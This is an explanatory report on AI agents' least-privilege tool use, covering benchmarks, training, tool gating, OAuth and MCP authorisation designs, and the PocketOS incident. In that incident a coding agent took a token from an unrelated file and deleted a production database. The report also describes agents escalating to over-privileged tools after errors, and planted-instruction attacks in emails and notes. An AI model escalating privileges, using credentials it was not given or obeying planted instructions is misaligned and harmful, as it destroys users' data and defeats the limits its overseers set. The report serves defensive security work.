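(The original totals for MiniMax, Grok, Gemini and GLM are calculations from the paper's rates for each type of risk.)

The rerun broadly supports the original ranking, except for Llama. In the rerun, Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, which ended the run before Llama could call a risk tool. The two studies also served the models differently and listed the tools in different orders. Newer versions have replaced most of these models, so the rates are a poor guide to what current agents do.

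### What happened after a temporary failure

Most of the over-privileged choices followed an error. GPT-5.2 used a risk tool prematurely in 53 scenarios. It did so 5 times as its first choice, 13 times after trying one standard tool and 35 times after trying two. Parkinson and colleagues also ran three small models with the errors switched off. Qwen3-8B then used a risk tool in 8.1% of scenarios, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 6.1%. With errors, their rates of premature use were 56.6% and 63.4%.

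The "any use" column shows a weakness in the main measure. Kimi K2.5 used a risk tool prematurely in only 18.0% of scenarios but used one eventually in 87.3%. It usually tried each of the three standard tools once, got three errors and then turned to a risk tool, which the main measure does not count. A second call to any standard tool would have worked. The agent couldn't be sure of that, and three failures justify using a risk tool more than one does, but retrying a tool that reports a temporary fault takes little effort.

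A low rate can also mean that the agent gave up. In the rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. This is safe, and some users would prefer it, but they would still have to get the task done.

### A newer model can still score badly on a different test

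The benchmark *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In its first task, an agent chooses among skills, which are written guides to doing a kind of job with certain tools. *FORTIS* reports failure rates from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4. In nearly all of these failures, the agent chose an unnecessarily powerful skill.

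Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed this FORTIS task 40.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% on ToolPrivBench. FORTIS deliberately makes its broad options attractive, for example by requiring fewer details to use them, and some of its requests are vague. The two benchmarks therefore test models under different conditions, and neither measures how often models choose over-privileged tools in general.

In the second task, an agent picks tools for a skill it has already received. Li and colleagues found over-privileged choices in 43.8% to 61.2% of cases, but they count a selection as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the approved minimum set. That includes selections that add a harmless, equally weak tool, so these figures may overstate the problem.

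### When there is no single least powerful option

Both benchmarks depend on privilege levels that researchers assigned, and they leave out or design away cases where the least powerful option is unclear. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looked for such cases in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Xu compares permissions by the operations they allow. If M(s) is the set of operations that permission s allows, then s is no more powerful than t when

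M(s) ⊆ M(t)

Sometimes each of two permissions allows operations that the other doesn't. An agent that needs to read details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can use either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services and allows some changes, while the other covers 565 operations in 27 services but is read-only. The first is safer if the main concern is exposing other services' data, and the second is safer if the main concern is unwanted changes.

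Xu generated tasks from the tables and found no single least powerful option for 29.8% to 33.3% of those on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services. For tasks based on Google's own groupings, the figure was 3.2%. These are shares of generated tasks, so they don't show how often a working agent meets the problem. Microsoft's own four-level scale doesn't always help with the choice. For example, it gives the same rating to two permissions that suit one task, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) and the other reaches 11.

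Six recent models picked a minimal set of permissions in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. This looks far better than the ToolPrivBench results, but the models only had to choose from a list of permissions and did not have to recover from a failed call. In 22.1% of decisions, they also picked a set that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's risk measures.

### A security principle in the prompt

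The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to follow least privilege. Yang and colleagues instructed agents to prefer tools with minimal permissions, avoid those with elevated permissions unless necessary, and respond to a failure by retrying or trying other tools at the same permission level. They found that the instruction helped, but less as failures accumulated.

Parkinson and colleagues tested this instruction alongside labels in each tool's description, which gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show why a lower premature rate is not enough:

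| What the agent received | Premature use | Any use | Task completed | Completed without a risk tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved premature use, but mostly by making the agent try every standard tool before using a risk tool. The instruction worked better, probably because it also advised the agent to retry. With both the labels and the instruction, the agent still used a risk tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

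Other models responded differently. The instruction cut Qwen3-8B's premature use from 56.6% to 29.8%, but the model's overall use of risk tools barely changed. The instruction alone raised the share of tasks GPT-5.2 completed without a risk tool from 50.9% to 68.9%, and adding labels did not raise it further.

Labels showing each tool's response time did not reduce premature use, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege. But they can also follow false information. In a smaller test on two models, labels still had most of their effect when the researchers replaced 30% of the privilege values with random numbers. A dishonest tool author could get an agent to choose a dangerous tool by labeling it as low-privilege, as with the MCP annotations described earlier.

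### Training an agent to prefer weaker tools

Ordinary safety training did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues tested two small models trained with AgentAlign, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Both became much less likely to carry out harmful tasks, but premature use of risk tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily teach it how to choose between tools for harmless ones.

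The researchers therefore trained three small Qwen models specifically to prefer weaker tools, in two stages:

1. In supervised training, the models learned from 1,994 examples in which an agent compares its tools' powers and retries after a temporary error.
2. In reinforcement learning, they practised on 1,199 other requests. The researchers used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which a model attempts the same task several times and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

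An attempt earned a base score of 1 for completing the task with standard tools alone, 0.3 for using a risk tool after trying all the standard ones, and −1 for using one earlier. The examples in the first stage were necessary. Without them, one model's scores fell almost to zero and stayed there.

Training reduced premature use by Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%. After training, the rate was 18.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers and 39.7% for the other 4-billion-parameter model. General ability changed little. Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 95.95% to 95.00%, and its score on a test of tool selection rose slightly. These tests don't measure whether the trained models completed more of the 544 tasks.

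The practice tasks were new, but their tools failed on the first call and worked on the second, exactly as in the benchmark. The models may therefore have learned, in part, that a second attempt always works.

A later experiment suggests that such training does not carry over easily. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks in which it ran real commands in isolated environments. The share of their own held-out tasks that it completed without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5% in the best of three training runs. The other two runs reached about 86% on a smaller test. But on ToolPrivBench with the default prompt, premature use stayed at about 45%.

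Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench. Premature use fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with a least-privilege instruction, and completed tasks rose from 514 to 533. They recommend using this training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes, because a trained model can still make the wrong choice.

### Hiding risky tools until a task needs them

An agent that correctly picks read_file can still call admin_shell later if admin_shell is on its list of available tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a method called Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which keeps risky tools off the list until a task needs them.

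The method relies on a contract for each tool, written in advance. The contract lists the facts that must be established before the tool can run, the facts the tool establishes, its cost and its risk level. For a medium- or high-risk tool, it also lists authorisation facts. For example, send_email is high-risk and needs the fact recipient_confirmed. The task's goal is also a fact, such as email_sent.

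Before each of the agent's steps, the gating software does the following:

1. If the goal has been reached, it shows no tools.
2. Otherwise, it looks for the sequence of tools with the lowest score that leads from the established facts to the goal.
3. It selects the tools at the start of that sequence that can run now.
4. It removes any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorisation facts are missing.
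5. If no tools remain, it shows the lowest-risk trusted tool that can establish a missing fact, such as one that asks the user to confirm a recipient. If there is no such tool, it shows no risky tool and asks for outside help.

The score in the second step is

score = total cost + λ × total risk

In the experiments, the software picks the route with the lowest score. Each tool adds 1 to a route's score, plus its risk multiplied by λ, which sets how strongly the software avoids risk. Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. A shortcut that uses one high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ, while a route through four low-risk tools scores 4. The software therefore picks the shortcut when λ = 0.5, because it scores 3, and the safer route when λ = 2, because the shortcut then scores 9.

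If a user asks the agent to write and send a reply to an email, send_email becomes available only after the agent has found the message, read it and drafted the reply. If the user asks only for a summary, send_email never becomes available, so an instruction planted in the message cannot make the agent call it.

Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 tasks with 100 simulated tools, using a scripted agent that obeyed every planted instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool. With all tools visible, every attack succeeded. Showing only the next tools needed for the task, without considering risk, reduced the attack success rate to 25%. The full method with λ = 2 reduced it to zero, and the agent still completed every task. With λ = 0.5, no attack succeeded either, but the agent failed half of the tasks that needed authorisation because the software kept choosing shortcuts that it then had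 to block.

With each of the seven language models, attacks succeeded on 25% of the attacked tasks without the risk check and on none with it. These results mainly confirm that an agent cannot call a tool that the software withholds. The 25% reflects how many of those tasks Iyer and Babu designed with a risky shortcut, so it doesn't estimate how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

The researchers also supplied each task's goal. Outside a benchmark, something has to derive that goal from the user's words. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that, in a similar system, dividing up a request this way can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt could ask for too much.

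### When a tool's declared effects are wrong

The gate relies on accurate contracts. If a tool that sends email is described in its contract as only saving drafts, the software will treat it as low-risk and show it without authorisation. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that wrong risk levels and missing authorisation facts can expose dangerous tools. They had two people label the tools and used the higher risk level when the labels differed, which helps with doubtful cases but not with false descriptions. The study of MCP servers described earlier found that descriptions often don't match the code.

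A contract can also be wrong about authorisation. In Iyer and Babu's model, running a tool adds its declared effects to the list of established facts. If a tool's contract lists confirming recipients as an effect but the tool doesn't check them, the software will still record recipient_confirmed and show send_email. When the researchers let planted text create authorisation facts directly, the attack success rate rose from zero to 25%. Some of the benchmark's contracts are also doubtful because they list reading an email as establishing approval to delete it, although reading a message does not show that the user wants it deleted.

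The model never removes an established fact, so send_email could remain available for a message to somebody else after the user has confirmed one recipient. Preventing this would require a rule about the address in the call, which the gate does not check.

*Authorization Architectures* describes a related system, AgenTRIM, that reconstructs and verifies tools' interfaces before filtering the tools. This could catch some false contracts, but a tool's behaviour can still change after the check.

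Neither ToolPrivBench nor Iyer and Babu's benchmark tests what happens when an agent picks the right tool and that tool then does more than the agent asked. Their simulated tools return a prepared reply and do nothing else. Given a choice between postmark-mcp's email tool and an administrator shell, an agent with a perfect score would have picked the email tool, and the server would still have copied the message to a stranger.

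## A token that could delete a database, and proposals for narrower credentials

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The agent used a token that PocketOS had reportedly created only to manage web domains.

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system.

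1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage.
2. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains.
3. It sent Railway's API, the interface for other programs, a single volumeDelete request. The API did not ask for confirmation.
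4. The volume held production data. Its backups disappeared along with it.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy.

Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the API deleted the volume immediately. It doesn't mention why PocketOS had created the token, so this report relies on Crane for that detail.

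Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane later confirmed it. In his own account, published before the recovery, Crane says the backups were stored in the deleted volume and were deleted with it, and he quotes Railway's documentation in support. Abdelwahab says that the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. He doesn't say which copy Railway used to recover the database.

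### The agent, the token and the deletion

The agent erred by deleting something nobody had asked it to delete, using a credential it had not been given for the task. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event. The reply also cites a rule against destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, but deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Crane's sounder lesson is that rules in a prompt are only advisory, and that the API and the token system have to enforce the limits.

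The user had not wanted the volume deleted, but the agent requested it in its call, so the deletion was not an unrequested action as defined earlier. The loss of the backups was an unrequested action, because neither the task nor the call mentioned them. The documentation did mention them, so their loss was an overlooked side effect.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane says that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower options: tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, and OAuth access, which gives an outside application the permissions that a user grants. He admits that Railway's token creation process steered users towards more access than they needed. A token for the staging environment alone would have protected the production data. But PocketOS needed to manage its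 domains, probably including those in production, and Abdelwahab lists no ordinary token that covers only domain changes. Crane is therefore wrong that Railway offered nothing narrower, but he has a point about the kind of limit PocketOS needed.

Railway's API made the mistake worse because it deleted data immediately, while deletions through the dashboard took effect after 48 hours. Another customer had already lost data this way on 13 April. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, the customer reports deleting the wrong volume through the API while trying to resolve a conflict between two. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so the API was evidently dangerous for people too.

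| Fault | Remedy | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the deletion and took a token from an unrelated file | Keep tokens where the agent cannot read them | The agent could not have made the call with this token |
| The token covered the whole account | Issue a token for domain changes only | Railway would have refused the deletion |
| The API deleted the volume and its backups immediately | Delay both deletions | PocketOS could have cancelled them |

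Railway has since adopted the third remedy. It covers volumes and their backups, but not data that someone deletes inside a volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for help after a command erased part of a production database. The volume still existed, so there was no volume deletion to cancel. Another participant replied that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

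Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent may reach. His claim that the server's fixed set of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can misuse those tools. The tokens' short lifetime and the limit on projects would still reduce the damage.

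### OAuth tokens and scopes

OAuth is a group of standards that let a user give one program access to an account at another service without handing over the password. The client is the program that wants access. The authorisation server issues tokens, and the resource server holds the data or does the work. In the Model Context Protocol (2025), the agent's MCP client is the OAuth client and the MCP server is the resource server. A typical connection works as follows:

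1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorisation server with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The user logs in there and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client's registered address with a one-time code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to each request, and the resource server checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

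A scope is usually a short label such as "mail.send", and the service decides what it means. The token also has an expiry time and should have an audience, the service meant to accept it. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The Railway token worked this way, so Railway had no reason to treat the agent's request differently from a PocketOS engineer's.

Clients using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are supposed to request only the scopes they need, but a general-purpose client often can't determine which those are. If the server doesn't specify any, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The protocol's designers intend that list to contain only basic scopes. MCP's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake, which leads a client following this fallback rule to request them all.

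The guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and adding more when an operation needs them. It also tells clients to keep their existing scopes when they request new ones, so that earlier operations continue to work. A token can therefore start narrow and become broad over a long job.

These rules don't apply to every server, because authorisation is optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's machine and communicates with the client over standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment. This arrangement doesn't ensure that those credentials are narrow or expire soon.

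### Reusing a consent for a new client

Some MCP servers are proxies, which connect agents to a service that has its own login system. Suppose a proxy gives agents access to a calendar company. The company sees the proxy as a single client with one fixed ID, regardless of which agent is using it. *Security Best Practices* explains how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The user connects an honest agent through the proxy and approves access on the calendar company's consent screen. The company stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
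2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send the result.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a connection for this new client, and the user clicks it.
4. The calendar company finds the cookie, skips the consent screen and sends the proxy a code.
5. The proxy exchanges that code for a calendar token, then sends a code of its own to the attacker's address. With this second code, the attacker can obtain a token for the proxy and use the calendar as the user.

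The proxy is a confused deputy because it lets one client use access that the user approved for another. The attack works only if the proxy has a fixed ID, lets new clients register themselves and doesn't ask for consent for each one, and if the calendar company remembers the earlier approval.

The current specification requires the consent check that was missing. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a proxy with a fixed ID to get the user's consent for each client that registers this way before sending the user to the other service. The security guidance adds that the proxy's consent page must show the client's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the result. The proxy must also reject any address that differs from the registered one. In the calendar example, the link would have opened a page asking the user to approve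 an unfamiliar client, though a careless user could still have approved it.

The fault has reportedly appeared in commercial servers. AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, says Obsidian Security reported a way to bypass the consent step on the MCP server of Square, a payment company.

The latest revision of the protocol also deprecates the registration method that the attack relies on, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. The replacement is Client ID Metadata Documents, in which a client identifies itself by a web address that hosts a description of it. Servers that still accept the older method need the consent check.

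### Passing on a token issued for another service

The second fault is token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token without checking that it was issued for that server, then forwards the token unchanged to another service. That service may trust the request on the assumption that the MCP server has checked the token.

An assistant might obtain a calendar token and send it to a booking server, which forwards it to the calendar. The calendar's log may show the request as coming from the assistant and omit the booking server, which makes an incident harder to investigate. An attacker with a stolen calendar token could also send it through the booking server to extract data.

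The current specification has three rules against this. The client must use the "resource" field to name the server it wants a token for. The server must reject any token that is not meant for it. If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token issued by that service's authorisation server and must not pass on the client's token.

The first rule restricts the token only if the authorisation server supports the field, although clients must send it either way. WorkOS says developers still widely omit the field and the server's check, even though the field has been compulsory since June 2025. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, presents the July 2026 revision as turning lessons from such failures into firm requirements. Those requirements can prevent new failures only if developers implement them.

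The separate token fixes the confusion over who holds which credential, but it can still grant more access than the job requires, as the mail token described earlier did.

### Token exchange and the names in a token

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a room at the Hotel Aurora for €120. The assistant passes the job to a booking agent run by another company, and the booking agent calls a payment service. The assistant has a token that the booking agent accepts. The booking agent should not forward that token to the payment service, so it needs a separate one for that call.

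One way to get it is the procedure that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), set out. The booking agent sends an authorisation server the token it received, which identifies the user. It can add a second token that identifies the booking agent, and it can name the payment service and the scope it wants. If the server agrees, it issues a new token, whose contents might include:

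```json
{
  "sub": "user-417",
  "aud": "https://pay.example",
  "scope": "pay",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" field identifies the user, and "aud" identifies the payment service. The outer "act" field identifies the booking agent, which is now acting for the user. The inner "act" field identifies the assistant, which acted before the booking agent.

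Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the booking agent keeps its own identity. They contrast it with impersonation, in which the token identifies only the user, so the payment service cannot distinguish the two. With delegation, the service could let the user make any payment but require an extra check when an agent is acting, and it could log both names. In the ServiceNow test, where one assistant recruited another, a similar record would have distinguished the admin from the assistant that did the copying.

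The standard allows such a token but doesn't guarantee it. The authorisation server decides whether to include both names, and the booking agent may request a narrower scope but doesn't have to. The exchange normally leaves the old token valid, and revoking it later does not automatically revoke the new one. If the authorisation server lets anonymous programs exchange tokens, a thief can turn one stolen token into others.

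The rights in the new token can be broader than they look. If the booking agent requests several scopes at several services, it is asking for every combination:

{read, pay} × {bookings, payments}

This gives four rights. The booking agent needs to read bookings and make payments, but it could also read payment records. Two separate tokens would avoid this.

The chain of names is also weak as evidence. The standard lets the payment service base its decision on the current actor and includes earlier actors only for information. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that there are no common rules for preserving and checking the chain over several exchanges. They propose six ways of handling the chain, which differ in whether later parties can verify it and how much of it each party sees.

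### Requests that name one payment

The scope "pay" doesn't limit whom the booking agent pays or how much. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), address this with a field called "authorization_details", in which a client describes the access it wants. For the hotel, the field could contain:

```json
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
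  "locations": ["https://pay.example"],
  "instructedAmount": {
    "currency": "EUR",
    "amount": "120.00"
  },
  "creditorName": "Hotel Aurora"
}]
```

A real request would also include the hotel's account number, since two businesses can share a name. The authorisation server shows the user these details and asks for consent, and the payment service checks the payment against those details. If a planted instruction then led the booking agent to request a €900 payment to somebody else, the service should refuse, even though the agent holds a valid token.

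The format also lets the client avoid the unwanted combinations by putting permission to read bookings in one object and permission to pay in another. Within a single object, the approved actions still apply to all the listed locations and types of data.

Comparing two requests is harder. If the user has approved one set of details and the booking agent later asks for another, the authorisation server has to decide whether the second set is narrower. Permission to write may include permission to read in one API but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore warn servers not to rely on simply comparing the objects. They define no general method of comparison, so the developers of each API have to supply the rules.

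An agent also has to know what details a service expects. Zehavi (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that the standard has no machine-readable way to describe them, so the client and the service have to agree on the format in advance. That is manageable for a bank and its partners, but awkward for an agent that encounters a new service during a task. Zehavi's draft would let clients look up the format and let services report which details were missing from a request.

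### Transaction tokens inside the payment company

The payment service is probably several programs. A gateway receives the request, a fraud checker examines it, a ledger records it and another program contacts the bank. If only the gateway checks the token, the programs behind it have to trust any request that reaches them from inside the company.

Transaction tokens are meant to carry the original request's limits through these inner steps. The OAuth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards, has been drafting them. In the hotel example, they would work as follows:

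1. The gateway checks the booking agent's token and asks an internal service for a transaction token.
2. The internal service issues a short-lived, signed token that identifies the user and the transaction. It can also include fixed details, such as the payee and the amount.
3. The gateway passes this token to the fraud checker, which passes it on with its own call to the ledger.
4. The ledger verifies the signature and compares the payment it is about to record with the details in the token.

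An intruder who controlled the fraud checker could not change €120 to €900 in the token without invalidating the signature. The ledger would still have to compare the token with the instruction, because a valid signature doesn't show that the token was issued for that instruction.

Transaction tokens are the only one of the proposals that extends to what happens inside a delegated tool. But the payment company issues the tokens and its own programs check them, and neither the user nor the booking agent can confirm that this happens. The tokens protect the company's programs from one another and don't help a user who distrusts the company as a whole.

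### Macaroons and limits that a recipient cannot remove

In the designs described so far, a server has to issue each narrower token. A macaroon is a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone, which computer scientists call offline attenuation. Researchers, most of them at Google, published the design in 2014.

A macaroon has an identifier, a list of limits called caveats, and a code that protects them. A function called HMAC computes the code by combining a secret key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but it is not feasible to produce the right code for a new message without the key, or to recover the key from a code.

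Suppose the payment service has a secret key K and creates a macaroon with the identifier n. It computes

σ₀ = HMAC(K, n)

and gives n and σ₀ to the assistant. The assistant adds a first caveat, c₁, which is "payee = Hotel Aurora", using the previous code as the key:

σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, c₁)

It then adds c₂, "amount ≤ €120", in the same way:

σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, c₂)

The assistant sends the booking agent n, c₁, c₂ and σ₂, but not the earlier codes. The booking agent can add a third caveat, c₃, such as "expires at 18:00":

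σ₃ = HMAC(σ₂, c₃)

When the booking agent presents the result, the payment service starts from K and repeats the calculation. If it arrives at σ₃, nobody has altered the list. The service then checks that the payment satisfies every caveat.

To remove the €120 limit, the booking agent would have to present n and c₁ with the matching code, σ₁. The agent has only σ₂, and it cannot recover σ₁ from it because σ₁ was the key that produced σ₂. If it deletes c₂ from the list and keeps σ₂, the service's calculation gives σ₁, which doesn't match. Changing c₂ to "amount ≤ €900" fails too, because computing the new code requires σ₁. The agent could add "amount ≤ €900" as a further caveat, but the service requires every caveat to hold, so the €120 limit would still apply.

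The guarantee covers only parties that never had the earlier codes. The assistant had σ₀ and can still use it to make a macaroon with no caveats. If somebody steals the assistant's copy, the limits it placed on the booking agent won't restrict the thief. The payment service could reduce this risk by adding its own caveats before it gives the assistant a macaroon.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the assistant could require a fresh statement from the user's bank that the user approved the payment on a phone. The booking agent would have to get that statement and present it with the macaroon.

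A macaroon avoids the shared-key weakness that Donno and colleagues found in their simulation, because the assistant and the booking agent never have K. But every program that checks macaroons needs K, so it could also create new ones.

Biscuit, an open-source token format, uses public-key signatures to remove this last problem. The service signs the first block of the token with its private key. Each block includes a new public key, and the token carries the private key that matches the one in the last block. To add a limit, the holder creates a new block with a fresh public key, signs it with the private key in the token, and replaces that private key with the one that matches the fresh public key. A recipient cannot remove the last block and add a different one in its place, because the previous holder has taken out the private key needed to sign it. Anyone with the service's public key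 can check the whole chain, but only the service can sign a first block. Holders write the limits in a logic language based on Datalog, and a program can evaluate them against each request.

With offline narrowing, PocketOS could have added a "domain changes only" limit to its token before storing it, without waiting for Railway to create a new type of token. Railway's API would still have needed to support the limit. One drawback of offline narrowing is that no central server records who narrowed a credential or passed it on. In their basic form, macaroons and Biscuit tokens are also bearer credentials, so a thief can use one for anything its limits allow.

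### Current status and the identity of agents

| Design | What it adds | Who can narrow it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The user's identity and the acting program's | Authorisation server | RFC 8693, Proposed Standard |
| Rich authorisation requests | Details such as payee and amount | Authorisation server, within the user's consent | RFC 9396, Proposed Standard |
| Transaction tokens | Details of one transaction inside a company | The company's token service | Developed as a draft in the IETF's OAuth working group |
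| Macaroons | Caveats that later recipients cannot remove | Any holder | Published research design |
| Biscuit | The same, with public-key checking | Any holder | Open-source specification |
| MCP authorisation | Consent for each client and checks on the audience | Authorisation server | Revision of 28 July 2026, optional |

A Proposed Standard has passed the IETF's review and is ready for developers to use. An Internet-Draft is a working document that expires after about six months unless its authors renew or publish it. The proposals by Zehavi and by Prasad and colleagues are Internet-Drafts from June 2026. Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that it was adding support for the new MCP revision across its products, and WorkOS still described that revision as current in September.

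Several of these designs depend on a reliable name for the agent. A token that names "booking-agent" is useful only if the authorisation server has established that the booking agent asked for it. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual draft from April, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to describe agents that act for people across several organisations. The draft proposes a common format for several kinds of token, including transaction tokens, which would also classify the type of actor.

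MCP's metadata documents solve part of the identity problem. When a client gives a web address as its ID, the authorisation server can confirm that the client's description came from that domain. But if the client runs on the user's own computer, the server cannot tell which local program will receive the result of the authorisation request. A malicious program could give a well-known client's address, and the consent screen would show that client's name. The specification requires authorisation servers to display where the result will go and recommends an extra warning when that is the user's own machine, but neither measure proves which program made the request.

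Official guidance on agents is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate existing standards but set no rules.

Better identification would also not change what the agent chooses to do. Even if Railway had known for certain that the request came from Cursor at PocketOS, the token would still have allowed the deletion. An identity check would not detect that an agent had followed a planted instruction, because the agent's identity would be the same as before.

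### Where a narrow credential stops helping

A limit in a token has no effect unless the service checks it. The payment service could verify the signature on the €120 request and still pay whatever amount the booking agent sends. The security guidance for MCP warns of a related mistake, in which a server relies on the scopes in a token without any authorisation logic of its own. The service must also refuse any request containing a caveat it doesn't understand, because ignoring the caveat would remove the limit.

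Someone also has to choose a credential's limits. PocketOS had narrower tokens available but ended up with the broadest by following what Abdelwahab calls the path of least resistance. A user who says "book the Hotel Aurora" has not specified a maximum price, a payee's account number or an expiry time. If the assistant fills these in, a planted instruction could influence its choices before any credential exists. Asking the user is safer, but according to MCP's guidance, people abandon consent screens that list too many scopes. Frequent requests for more access also interrupt the work.

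Tight limits can also block what the user wants. If the hotel adds a €4 city tax, a token for exactly €120 won't cover the bill. The booking agent has to go back for another approval, or the user has to allow some margin at the start. A limit of €150 would avoid the interruption but let the agent overpay by up to €26.

Even if a credential has the right limits and the service checks them, it does not restrict what the service itself can do. A token for one €120 payment cannot stop the payment service from charging a second time by mistake or selling the user's details to an advertiser. The user needs other protection against these risks, such as a spending limit at the bank or a contract with the payment company.

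The PocketOS backups show the same gap. Even if the company had given its agent a token that could delete only one abandoned staging volume, and the agent had used it correctly, the API would also have deleted that volume's backups under Railway's old rules, although neither the task nor the call included them.

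## Checking each tool call against a policy: CaMeL, Progent and MiniScope

A token that allows sending mail works for both a message the user wanted and one caused by a planted instruction. To tell the two apart, a developer can put ordinary code between the agent and its tools. The language model can propose any call, but the code examines each one and decides whether to allow it.

Three designs from 2025 check tool calls against a policy in different ways. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, turns the user's request into a program and tracks where each value in it came from. Progent applies rules to the names and arguments of tool calls. MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions a task needs.

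### CaMeL: a plan that the document cannot change

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, divides the work between two language models. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The reading model handles files, emails and web pages, but it can only return values, not call tools. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, trace this division to Simon Willison's "dual-LLM pattern".

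For the request "send the notes to Ana", the planning model might write:

```python
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
ana = find_contact("Ana")
send_email(to=ana.email, body=notes.text)
```

An ordinary program called an interpreter runs this code line by line and makes the tool calls. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later proposal for verifying such plans, the interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each call, that tool's policy checks the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

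Suppose the policy for send_email requires that the address came from the user or the user's contacts, and that the recipient may read the body. The labels would be:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| ana.email | The user's contacts | The user |
| notes.text | The people who wrote the notes | The user, Ana and the other participants |

The policy allows the message to Ana. A participant could add a line to the notes telling AI assistants to send a copy to eve@example.com. This attack would fail even without the labels, because the planning model never reads the notes. Its program still has one recipient, and the interpreter sends one message.

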